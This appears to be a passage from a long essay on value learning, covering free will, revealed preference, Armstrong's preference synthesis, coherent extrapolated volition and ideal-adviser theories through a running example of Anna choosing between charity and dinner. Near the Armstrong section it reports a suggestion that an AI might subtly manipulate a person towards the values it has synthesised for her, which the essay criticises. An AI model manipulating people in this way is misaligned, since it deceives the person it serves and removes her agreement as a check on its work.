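In a 1971 paper on free will, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of why these might have special authority. He described two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on that desire instead of the craving. He therefore identifies with the desire to abstain, and when he takes the drug he can fairly say that the craving overpowered him. The willing addict is happy with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded, so it is fully his own, while the unwilling addict's craving is like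 an outside force. On this account, an assistant should ask Anna which of her desires she wants to act on. If she says she wishes she could give on stressful evenings too, the desire to give is hers in a way that the desire for dinner isn't.

But a cynic will ask why Anna has that wish. Caplan's drinker gets pity when he says he was a fool, and would get at least as much if he truly wished to be free of his craving. In Dai's model, the hidden part could easily produce such a wish in Anna. She would gain a reputation for longing to be more generous without giving more than she already does. Appealing to a desire about desires makes the problem worse in one respect, because such a desire is even easier to have without giving anything up.

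The philosopher Gary Watson raised a more general difficulty in 1975. A desire about desires is still a desire, so it is unclear why it should have more authority than the others. If its authority depends on a still higher desire, the chain never ends. Frankfurt later answered that the chain can stop when a person is wholehearted, meaning she is satisfied with her endorsement and doesn't want to revise it, but a self-deceived hypocrite can be satisfied in the same way.

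An endorsement can begin as a way to win approval and still become part of what a person values, which weakens the cynic's point. Many people became honest because their parents praised them for it, and few would say that honesty is therefore not one of their own values. The assistant should worry if an endorsement still depends on approval. It could watch whether Anna still wants to be a giver when she is among friends who think charity is a waste of money. If she does, concern for her reputation is a poor explanation of her wish.

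### Where observers see the true self

When someone has two conflicting desires, other people often feel sure which one is really theirs. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) describes the philosopher Joshua Knobe's discussion of Mark Pierpont, a member of the "ex-gay" movement who still felt attracted to men. Knobe thought that who people took the real Pierpont to be would depend on whether they thought a gay life was worth living. The writer Noah Millman replied that the real Pierpont was the one in conflict, because both the desires and the repression came from him.

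Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested Knobe's idea in experiments and found that observers saw more of a person's true self in good behaviour than in bad, and that the observers' own moral values affected what they saw. The samples were small, with 130 people in one study and 201 in another.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. Peer Community in Registered Reports reviewed and accepted their plan before they collected any data, so they could not adjust it to suit the results. Participants read about people who had changed and said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society, or from neither. The true self was chosen by 65% when someone overcame alcoholism and by 35% when someone became an alcoholic. In most of the other cases, too, more participants attributed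 good changes than bad ones to the true self, but a boss's change for the worse seemed more authentic than a change for the better, by 59% to 44%.

Other stories described changes that liberals or conservatives would welcome. For example, one person stopped denying global warming and began to support the environment, and another went from atheism to religion. Participants rated, from 1 to 9, how much each change came from a true self that had been there all along.

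| Participants | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Independents | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives each thought that people who adopted their side's values had become who they really were. The difference between the two groups was much larger than in the original study, while the general preference for good changes was smaller but still clear.

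These participants judged strangers from a sentence or two, and someone who knew Anna well might do better. Still, the result is uncomfortable for anyone who has to decide which of her desires is really hers. Alexander gave the example of a wealthy liberal who wants higher taxes for conservation but won't give up her fuel-hungry car. Without knowing anything more about her, an environmentalist will be inclined to say that she really cares about nature but is weak, and an opponent of the taxes that she really likes her car and is posing. Even Alexander's case for the conscious mind relies partly on its being open to morality, the feature that makes observers call a desire authentic.

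The people who design Anna's assistant, or label examples for it to learn from, could make the same mistake without noticing. If most of them admire charity, they will tend to agree that the real Anna gives, and their agreement may look like evidence about her. One check is to ask the same people about a second woman, who says looking after herself matters most and buys dinner on calm evenings, but gives her money away when stressed. Anyone who trusts a person's words or calm choices should conclude that this woman really wants dinner. If the labellers say she too really wants to give, their answers reflect their own values.

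## Correcting mistakes and combining conflicting preferences

Labellers who admire charity will probably decide that the real Anna is the one who gives. An assistant could rely less on their opinion by working from what Anna chooses and wants now. Some economists would keep only the rankings that a person's choices never contradict. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong would instead keep the conflicting preferences, weight them and add them up.

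### Ranking only what choices agree on

Economists usually treat choices as evidence of what a person really wants. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose respecting a person's choices simply because she made them, without guessing what lies behind them. Under their rule, x ranks above y if she never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses x over y and sometimes y over x, neither ranks above the other.

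They describe each choice by a set of options, X, and an ancillary condition, d. An ancillary condition is a circumstance of choosing that may affect what the person picks but shouldn't affect anyone's judgement of the result, such as an anchor or the order of a list. Let C(X, d) be whatever the person is willing to choose from X under d. Then x ranks above y if

y is not in C(X, d), for every X that contains both x and y and every d.

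This ranking can't be circular. Suppose A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, and someone offered the person all three. She would have to pick one, but whichever she picked, a higher-ranked option would have been available, which contradicts the rule.

The stamp collector chose in a circle only when she compared the stamps in pairs. If she takes A when she can have any of the three, then C doesn't rank above A. A still ranks above B, and B above C, so A is the only stamp with nothing ranked above it. The money pump gave her no way to decide which preference to drop, but this choice among all three may be enough to decide it.

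The rule also works when anchors affect choices. Suppose the most a student would pay for a keyboard varies from $16 to $56, depending on the number he has just seen. The rule ranks the keyboard above $10 and below $60, but does not rank it against $30. The smaller the anchor's effect, the narrower the range of amounts left unranked against the keyboard. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule can rank more options than theirs without sometimes overruling what the person chose.

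The rule gives no ranking for Anna, because she sometimes chooses dinner over giving and sometimes giving over dinner. If the assistant discards the choices she made when stressed, giving ranks higher, and if it discards the ones she made when calm, dinner does.

One way round this is to say that Anna's choices don't conflict, because dinner after a bad day is arguably a different option from dinner after a good one. Bernheim and Rangel don't treat hunger as an ancillary condition, because it changes what a person gets out of a meal. To decide such cases, they suggest asking whether the condition would still be there if someone else made the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, but the time at which Anna makes a choice no longer matters if someone else chooses for her. Her exhaustion is like the car's colour, because if the assistant booked her dinner on a stressful evening, she would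 still be exhausted when she ate it.

The same test gives a different answer for the ten dinner vouchers. If Anna buys them on a stressful evening and uses them over the following year, her stress affects the choice but not most of the dinners. If she would have refused them on a calm evening, the vouchers and the $450 can't be ranked against each other. An ordinary stressful evening is harder to classify, because her stress affects both how she chooses and how much good the dinner does her. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will make this distinction differently.

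### When to discard a choice

They would discard a choice if the person misunderstood the options. She may have noticed only a few of them, forgotten something relevant or wrongly predicted what would follow. Evidence that she misunderstood has to come from something other than the choice itself. Suppose she picks one option when an experimenter describes everything aloud, and another when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark for her to read, we should trust the first choice.

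American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, and some get hit by cars, but nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's system for predicting rewards whenever the user encounters a cue associated with the drug. They would therefore disregard choices made around such cues and rely on others, such as commitments made in advance.

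On this account, a mistake is a choice that someone makes while misunderstanding her options and that contradicts her better-informed choices. Wanting the wrong thing doesn't count as a mistake, so Anna's stressed choices are hard to discard. She knows what dinner costs and that the charity will go without. The assistant could check whether stress makes her forget the charity by reminding her of it before she books. If she books anyway, the assistant has no grounds for discarding the choice. The case for discarding a voucher purchase is stronger, because projection bias leads her to overestimate how much she will want the dinners on other evenings.

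The rule ignores what people say about their choices, so invented reasons can't affect it. But invented reasons can affect which choices are discarded, because Bernheim and Rangel would accept a person's statement that she had overlooked something. Anna might sincerely say the next morning that the charity had slipped her mind, even if it hadn't. Bernheim and Rangel also suggest testing what she knows when she chooses, which is safer.

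The rule works less well for hypocrisy. Suppose Anna donates whenever her colleagues can see and dines out whenever they can't. She fully understands her options in both cases, so the rule discards neither choice and leaves the options unranked. If her colleagues could always see, the rule would rank donating first, even if she only wanted their approval.

Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with breaking the tie by following what Anna does most often. The count depends on how one divides up situations, and people may choose best in conditions that are rare. A more stressful job would also reverse Anna's count without changing her values.

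They also don't think a choice about how to choose should settle the matter. If Anna signs a standing order to charity on a calm evening, she adds one more calm-evening choice to the record. That can remove rankings but never create them, because a ranking has to hold across every choice. The new choice would help only if someone gave it authority over her other choices, and asking Anna whether it should have that authority would produce yet another choice. Gary Watson raised the same regress as an objection to Harry Frankfurt's account of desires about desires.

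### Whether there is a rational self to recover

Many behavioural economists want a full ranking of a person's options, so they treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what she would have preferred if she had reasoned correctly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists can explain the errors that the shell produces, but economists assume the agent inside without explaining how its mind works.

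One of their examples is the endowment effect. In an experiment with coffee mugs, the median valuation was $7.12 among students who already had a mug and $3.12 among those who chose between a mug and money. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

Another is a version of the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles. Many people would rather have $500,000 for certain than a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would rather have a 10% chance of $2,500,000 than an 11% chance of $500,000. Let a be the utility of $500,000 and b the utility of $2,500,000, with nothing counting as 0. The first preference requires

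a > 0.1b + 0.89a, or 0.11a > 0.1b,

and the second requires 0.1b > 0.11a. No utility function satisfies both, but expected utility theory is equally happy with someone who changes either preference.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two suppliers sell identical energy and a customer picks the more expensive one, that is a mistake because price ranks the suppliers independently of what the customer thinks. No such standard ranks an apple against a chocolate bar, or giving to charity against buying dinner.

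Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging people towards better choices, describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. To apply the last condition to Anna, we would have to assume what she really wants before looking at the evidence. With complete self-control she would always do what she really wanted, but we don't know whether that is giving or having dinner.

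Hausman questioned the claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis, and said his view differed from that of the economists Infante and colleagues were criticising. A defender of purified preferences can also do without the inner agent by defining them as the preferences a person ought to have, given the desires she already has, whether or not any part of her has them yet.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, finds this version more plausible but argues that it often fails too. She imagines someone choosing between a small flat with a short commute and a large one near the countryside. After an annoying journey he picks the first, and after seeing pictures of nature at the estate agent's he picks the second, although he considers both influences irrelevant. Even if rationality requires him to settle on one ranking, it doesn't follow that his existing desires determine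 which one. Until he settles it, there may be no fact about which flat is better for him by his own standards.

Vague desires cause similar trouble. Suppose he wants a tasteful flat, and changing a single fitting, such as an ornate door handle, can never turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one. He will be indifferent to each change if the landlord replaces the fittings one at a time, yet he will prefer the last flat to the first. Transitivity requires him to count at least one of the changes as an improvement, but he could choose any of many changes without going against anything he wants.

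Thoma's argument allows some corrections. Someone who wants the cheapest energy and misreads a tariff has a settled preference, and we can recover it. But if Anna's desires don't settle how to weigh her own rest against a stranger's need, a purified ranking would be only one of several she could reasonably adopt. Thoma notes that Bernheim and Rangel's approach avoids this fallacy by allowing options to stay unranked. Leaving them unranked is accurate, but it gives little help to an assistant deciding how to spend $50.

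### Building one utility function from partial preferences

Armstrong wanted a procedure that always produces an answer. In his 2019 research agenda, he starts from the impossibility theorem he had proved with Mindermann and concludes that preferences have to come from something other than behaviour. He looks for them in the mental models people use when they imagine what might happen.

Armstrong uses "partial preference" to mean a mental comparison of two situations that differ in only one respect. Someone may wish to be rich rather than poor, or avoid an alley because she imagines a mugger in it. An AI would have to work out which features of her thinking stand for money or muggers by finding the ones that best predict money and muggers in the world. He admits that counting these comparisons as her preferences is a normative assumption.

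Most people have only a few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so the AI has to ask about others. Armstrong limits the AI to "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that someone can answer from a single mental picture. A long scenario or a chain of arguments could create the preference it was meant to find.

Even short questions carry some of this risk. An earlier post, *Resolving human values completely and adequately*, imagines someone who has never thought about liposuction. He will be against it if he first hears that lazy people can use it to cheat, and in favour if he first hears that efficient people can use it to optimise. *Full toy model for preference learning*, which works through the agenda with an imaginary robot, deals with changing answers by asking the same question in many phrasings. Each preference gets an average weight for its strength and a standard deviation for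 how much the answers vary. The robot can also want the procedure to subtract the standard deviation from the weight, so that unstable preferences count for less.

The AI then groups similar preferences and extends them to new situations. A fear of being mugged might become a general dislike of violence and theft. Some concepts don't extend well. Someone who likes "natural" products may not know whether a food that nobody has invented yet would count as natural. The AI then uses what they associate with the word, such as health, tradition or a lack of pollution. Armstrong gives less weight to answers about very strange situations.

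This stage also removes some factual errors. If a man wants to date someone because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the AI records that he wants happiness and respect, and would discourage him from dating her if he was wrong about the effects. If Anna wants dinner to help her relax but always sleeps badly afterwards, the assistant should look for a better way for her to relax. Cruelty remains, because it isn't a factual error. Armstrong says that if a person is selfish or bigoted, the utility function will reflect that.

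Finally, the AI adds the weighted preferences together. Armstrong thinks people's preferences are rarely completely opposed, so maximising the total will often produce a compromise. For example, an altruist with murderous urges might do charity work and play aggressive video games.

### Anna's weights

Suppose the assistant finds that Anna's wish to give has a weight of 3 and her wish for comfort a weight of 4. If she has to spend the whole $50 on one or the other, the assistant books dinner because comfort has the greater weight.

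But Anna also says that she wants to be a more generous person. This is a meta-preference, which in Armstrong's scheme raises or lowers the weights of other preferences. If it multiplies the weight of her wish to give by 1.5, that weight rises to 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, and giving outweighs the competing preference. Any multiplier above 4/3 has the same effect. The assistant's decision therefore depends on how much it trusts what she says about who she wants to be, and nobody has found a reliable way to check whether such wishes are sincere.

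Multiplying is a simplification. In the robot example, meta-preferences move weights up or down by fixed amounts, so Anna's would have to add more than 1 to her wish to give. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* replaces the simple sum with a best fit. Let x be how much better giving is than dinner. One preference pulls x towards 3 and the other towards −4, and the x that minimises

(x − 3)² + (x + 4)²

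is −0.5, so dinner still wins. With 4.5 in place of 3, the best fit is 0.25 and giving wins. The tipping point is again 4/3.

The result is less sensitive to the weights if Anna can split the money. Suppose the first few dollars matter most on each side, so that giving away a share s is worth 3√s and spending the rest on dinner is worth 4√(1 − s). The best split is s = 9/25, which sends $18 to charity and leaves $32 for a cheaper dinner. Raising the weight on giving from 3 to 4.5 sends about $28 to charity. Trusting her wish a little more therefore moves some of the money instead of all of it. This makes Armstrong's compromises most useful for decisions that come in degrees, unlike having a child.

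A hypocrite can easily distort the weights, because wanting to be generous requires no sacrifice until someone acts on it. Armstrong says that a weak meta-preference need not overrule a strong ordinary preference, which helps if the AI can measure the strength of each. In a discussion of the proposal, Wei Dai raised the separate worry that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That seems sensible, but someone then has to judge which meta-preferences are terrible, and the labellers' own values could influence that judgement.

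Invented reasons cause a subtler problem. Anna's belief that she has earned a rest may not have caused any of her dinners, but if she now thinks about dinner in those terms, it counts as a partial preference. Suppose the assistant gives it a weight of 1, on top of the 4 for comfort. Dinner then has a total weight of 5, so the multiplier must exceed 5/3, and 1.5 is no longer enough. Grouping similar preferences should prevent this, but only if the assistant recognises that the two preferences express the same wish.

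Mood also changes the weights. Armstrong builds a utility function for one moment and suggests that it may make sense to average over a longer period. He says a short period gives passing urges too much influence, while a long one leaves more room for manipulation and drift. An average for Anna would also depend on how many calm and how many stressful evenings the assistant happened to include.

### Whether people need a utility function

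Armstrong aims for a utility function, despite how inconsistent people are, mainly because utility functions tend to stay the same when an agent can modify itself, while other kinds of preference tend to change. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, he predicted that as people gain more control over their own minds, they will push themselves towards utility functions to avoid pointless losses. If preferences are going to settle anyway, he would rather start from a reasonable synthesis than let them drift until they stop. Utility functions are also easier to move from one agent or situation to another.

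This argument depends on a forecast of what people with good control over their minds would do. The losses he has in mind resemble those of the stamp collector, who could also avoid them by refusing to keep trading. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rationality requires one consistent ordering, and if they are right, those people might keep some of their inconsistencies. Portability is a stronger reason for an assistant that has to act in situations Anna has never faced, though it doesn't show that any particular function is hers.

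A fixed function may also stop matching the person's values. Suppose the assistant expects that in a few years Anna's concern for charity will have a weight of either 0 or 10, with equal probability. In a similar case in the earlier post, the AI reasonably settles on the average, 5. It will then pursue a goal that Anna doesn't have in either future. Armstrong recognises that many people see moral growth as part of who they are, and says it is hard to allow growth without letting values change at random.

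### Objections to the synthesis

Dai doubted that an AI could extend people's preferences in the way Armstrong describes. Dai values positive conscious experiences, but he can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. People try to answer such questions by doing philosophy, and he didn't see how standard machine learning could do that philosophy for them. Armstrong replied that the difficulty arises in an earlier step, working out what a person's concepts refer to, and agreed that standard machine learning can't do this yet.

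Armstrong later worked on a related problem he calls model splintering, in which the concepts behind a goal break down (AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, 2022). His example is the ether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light. When they gave it up, not all of their earlier results became wrong, but someone had to find a new framework and extend the results into it. Values could need the same treatment. Physicists can test a new framework by experiment, however, and it is not obvious what could test a new version of Anna's idea of generosity.

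Charlie Steiner, who is sympathetic to the project, argued that once the designers have chosen a model of the person and a procedure for learning her values, no further "actual preferences" remain for the AI to check its answer against. In his view, the best it can do is model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong agreed, and said this was why he talks about synthesising a utility function rather than learning one.

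In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner also complained that the scheme has too many hand-designed parts. He compared it to early work on image recognition, where researchers first built in features they understood, then got better results with large models and a lot of computing power. He was especially wary of meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them.

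Armstrong accepts that many of his design choices are arbitrary. He hopes they won't matter much, because a synthesis that includes all of a person's preferences will include their strong objections to disasters. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to stop a powerful AI from doing something terrible. It doesn't help with Anna's $50, where neither answer is a disaster and the result depends on the arbitrary choices.

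Another commenter imagined a man who chooses at random between sleeping, picking flowers and killing cats, and asked whether the AI would notice that he has no values or invent some to explain what he does. Armstrong replied that the AI would have to assume the man was roughly like other people, and would probably treat him as a basic human being who was crazy. People who form a preference only when someone asks are a milder case, and the procedure will give them a utility function too. The designers could at least tell from a large standard deviation across phrasings that the weights mean little.

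The most troubling objection concerns how people will react when the AI tells them what they really prefer. Armstrong expects that they will almost inevitably disagree, partly because they dislike having values imposed on them. He suggests letting them help build the utility function so that they are more likely to accept it. But he also suggests that designers who are confident that the result is safe might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person towards it. A reader asked why people couldn't change the result when they disagreed, and warned that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less.

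Armstrong wants to remove any incentive for the AI to influence what it is learning, and he expects people's other preferences to stop it from forcibly rewriting them. But the reader is still right, and Steiner's point makes the problem worse. If there are no actual preferences to compare the result with, Anna's reaction is one of the few checks left. If the assistant steers her until she agrees, her agreement is no longer evidence that it got her values right.

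## What a better-informed, more reflective self would want

An assistant could ask what Anna would agree to if she knew more and had thought for longer, instead of steering her towards agreement. Philosophers have long used such hypothetical wishes to define what is good for a person, and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed fulfilling them as a goal for a very powerful AI. Anna's present opinion would no longer decide the matter, but someone would have to specify what kind of thinking the better-informed Anna had done.

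### Ideal advisers

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) gives an account of what is good for a person, as opposed to what is morally right. He starts with a person, A, and imagines an idealised version of him, A+, who knows everything about A's body, mind, history and surroundings, can picture it all vividly, and reasons perfectly about how to achieve his ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want himself to want if he were in A's place. Asking what A+ wants for himself as he is would give the wrong answer, because A+ has no use for more information, while A may need it badly.

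In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make this worse. Lonnie-Plus, his better-informed self, knows this and knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear fluids, but would still want him to drink them. Railton thinks facts such as Lonnie's dehydration make the fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus's advice only reflects those facts.

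In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed a related test: a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts at the right moments. A man who has feared all dogs since one bit him might lose his fear this way, but his love of music would probably survive anything he learned about it. Brandt did not allow the process to rely on rewards, the prestige of whoever supplies the facts, or artificially induced feelings such as relaxation.

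Both accounts deal well with ignorance. Anna-Plus would know how dinner feels after a bad day and what $50 does for the people who receive it. But she might still be torn, and Railton's definition leaves her mood unspecified, so we still have to decide which state she should judge from. Railton accepts that several sets of wants might be equally good for someone. He also accepts that a fully informed person could have cruel wants, and thinks we should object to those on moral grounds.

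### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a similar case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, meaning what he would want if he knew better, is box B.

The full proposal is based on what people would wish if they not only knew more but also thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI acts where many people's corrected wishes agree. It also checks whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it works out what his desires imply.

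In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and gives an invented reason, that Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's mind would find that he simply hates Steve. It would also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that this hope would grow stronger over the years. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The example depends on Fred having a principle that condemns his real motive. Anna has no principle against being tired, so she might still want dinner if the assistant removed her story about earned rest.

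Yudkowsky expected many wishes to be less clear than Fred's. He proposed three measures of the difficulty, which he called ad hoc and hoped to replace.

| Measure | What it tracks | How Anna might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the corrected wish is | After reflection, she might favour either giving or dinner |
| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | She would feel guilty about the dinner and resentful about the donation |
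| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the result to her now | She would need months of argument before she accepted it |

Distance is short if the person would readily agree with the result once someone explained it, medium if she would first need a long education, and long if it would make no sense to her. Leaving out Steve's murder is a medium-distance correction.

Yudkowsky wanted all three to make the AI less ready to act, and to weaken instructions to do something much faster than instructions not to. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody now can follow, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone destroying it. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

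Yudkowsky had second thoughts before he finished the document. He worried that requiring broad agreement for every change might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He meant CEV only as a starting procedure, which could work out what procedure people would prefer and then rewrite itself. He therefore came to see the rules about agreement as features of a pleasant society that the starting procedure might not need.

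Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could offer all three at once, work out which she would enjoy most, or let her choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. It could also predict what she would ask for after learning that her preferences were circular. If the prediction varied wildly with how someone explained the circularity to her, the AI could use one of the other approaches.

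Where people's corrected wishes disagree, Arbital would have the AI not intervene. If those wishes seemed to agree on nothing, not even on avoiding death, the designers should suspect their definition of "corrected wishes". But Arbital warns against trying a dozen definitions, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose flaws nobody could see.

### Comparing lives from the inside

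Choosing a career or a religion might change who someone is. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) asks how anyone could compare what she would love and hate as each of the different people she might become. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati argues that it takes a certain kind of person to fully appreciate a life of close attention to others, or a life of determined indifference to them. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that no stable personality would remain to prefer either.

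Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how the adviser would learn what each life is like. Reports of a life may leave out something that only experience can teach. If the adviser lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones change how she experiences the later ones. For example, someone who remembers many first kisses can't find out what a first kiss is like for someone who has never had one. If she forgets each life before the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she will remember many conflicting verdicts, each based on different values, and will need yet another set of values to weigh them. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel adds that the limits idealisation removes help shape our capacity to value things as we do.

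Defenders have several replies. In *Against utilitarianism*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that Sobel demands an adviser who never errs, a standard no other moral theory could meet either. Gwern also describes Anton Tupa's reply that an adviser can assess a life without adopting its outlook. A commenter suggests that if well-informed versions of a person recommend different lives, those lives may be incomparable. Norlin proposes giving the adviser only the information that the actual person could take in, which he thinks Rosati might accept.

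These replies answer the objection for a modest version of the adviser. She can warn Lonnie about the milk without having lived every possible life, and she could probably advise Anna about $50. The objection remains strong for choices that change what a person cares about, such as having a child. She could still rule out some options, but her ranking of the rest might depend on which life she remembered best.

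Rosati also doubts that people should care what their advisers want. If a tactless person hurts her friends, her adviser needs empathy to understand how much. She may lack that empathy herself, and so may not care what the adviser wants. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers part of Rosati's case by counting a person's ideals among her motives. Someone who wishes she were kinder has a reason to listen to a kinder version of herself, but this won't persuade someone without that wish.

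### Why a subjectivist should idealise at all

Subjectivists hold that things are good for a person because she wants them. David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who believes this should correct the person's wants. We change the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks it better. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, improving a person's judgement seems to make sense only if her judgement tracks something independent of it, which subjectivists deny.

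Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defended idealisation against this challenge, although he had earlier criticised full-information accounts. He replies that people often want an option as they falsely imagine it. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we would have her cleanse her palate between flavours and taste them in different orders. This gives her an accurate idea of each flavour, and we can choose these precautions without first deciding which flavour she ought to prefer. Idealisation therefore has an independent fact to track, what the option would be like, but whether the option is good for her still depends on her informed desire.

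Enoch also suspected that idealisation cuts the link between a person and her good. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) grants that such a link is appealing because it helps explain why people should take an interest in their own good. Sobel replies to Enoch that people don't usually feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. For example, travellers ask locals about restaurants because they expect the answer to improve their choice. Enoch was not persuaded, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

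Sobel's reply works for forecasts, since it gives Anna a reason to learn what her $50 buys and how she will feel after dinner. It does much less to justify making her calmer, kinder or more consistent, because those changes alter how she responds to an accurate picture of the options. Yudkowsky's proposal includes several such changes, which need a further argument. One possible argument is that people want to be calmer or kinder, but then the choice of procedure depends partly on their wishes about themselves.

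In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) makes a related argument about things a person wants for their own sake. He argues that Railton's account either cannot easily explain why an adviser's wishes should bind anyone, or becomes circular. His conclusion applies only to Railton's account in its current form. It does not affect the milk case, since Lonnie already wants to feel better and is wrong only about the means.

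### Who chooses the procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was inclined to believe that a person's values are whatever an idealised version of her would value, but he came to doubt that this could settle what she should do. He accepts the easy corrections, such as when a man cares about the happiness of a puppy that is really an unconscious robot. Learning this would end the man's concern, and he would be glad to know.

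But Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This creature wants to fill the world with strange patterns of light, and insists that choosing happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious that Carlsmith can't, or reflection may have made its values alien to his. In another example, a novel with no false statements or bad logic reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterwards she would say she had learned something.

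To tell insight from brainwashing, a theorist has to choose a procedure for reflection. Carlsmith sees three ways to choose one, each with a problem.

The facts alone can't determine how to idealise a person's values, even if full information seems like a neutral standard. They don't settle how much weight an intuition deserves against a principle, or why calm judgements should count for more than heated ones.

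If the person chooses the method of reflection using her present views, those views may conflict, or she may pick a method that would lock in her errors. It is also unclear why her wishes about reflection should outrank her other wishes.

If Anna's idealised views choose the idealising procedure, the definition is circular, because the theorist needs a procedure to find out which one she would choose. Requiring that she approve of the procedure after going through it rules out very little, because a brainwasher who turned her into a miser could also make her grateful for it. Longer reflection doesn't remove the difficulty either, because if ten copies of Carlsmith thought for a thousand years, a hundred copies could always think for longer and check their work.

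Carlsmith also thinks idealised values can't replace choosing. Suppose Anna believes she should do whatever she would do with full information, and she then gets full information. Her rule now amounts to doing whatever she would do in the position she is already in, so she still has to decide.

Anna can still use part of the idea. She can correct mistakes about how to get what she wants, and she can treat her hypothetical selves as advisers and decide how far to trust each one. Carlsmith thinks hardly any plausible version of himself would devote his life to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake even if those versions disagree about much else.

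His circularity objection mainly threatens the theory that idealised wishes make things valuable. An assistant might need only to predict reliably what Anna would regret. But indeterminacy is a problem for the assistant too, because it must choose a kind of reflection before it can ask what Anna would think after reflecting.

### What reflection does to people's judgements

Psychology gives some reason to doubt that people who think carefully will reach the same conclusions whatever procedure they follow. If they did, the choice of procedure would matter little.

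Reflection can remove an invented reason. Anna might see from her diary that she eats out as often after a delayed train as after hard work, and stop explaining the dinners as earned rest. Or she might replace that explanation with a theory that she needs regular treats to avoid burning out, which she can't disprove from the diary. So a reason that survives reflection may be true, or just harder to test. People may also drop every reason and keep the judgement, as in the experiments on moral dumbfounding.

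In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that professional philosophers were about as susceptible to the order of moral examples as other people, even though philosophers should be better at spotting such problems. In one pair of examples, a runaway trolley was about to kill five people. Someone could divert it onto a track where it would kill one person in the first version, or push a man into its path in the second. People who read about pushing first tended to judge the two acts more alike. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which says it can be worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. This matters for reflection because a philosopher may use that principle to judge the next case.

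In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. Neither the pause nor expertise on the issue reduced the effects of order or wording. This is evidence against assuming that training and a little more thought will make order irrelevant. It doesn't show that most philosophers' considered views depend on how a case happens to be presented, because the effects are changes in average answers to short puzzles.

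Greater ability may not help either. In a study of 1,111 American adults published in 2017, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed some people how many patients got better or worse with and without a skin cream. More patients got better with the cream than without it (223 against 107), but a smaller share did (75% against 84%), so the cream seemed to do harm. Other people saw the same numbers presented as the effect on crime of banning concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On guns, their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives were also the most divided.

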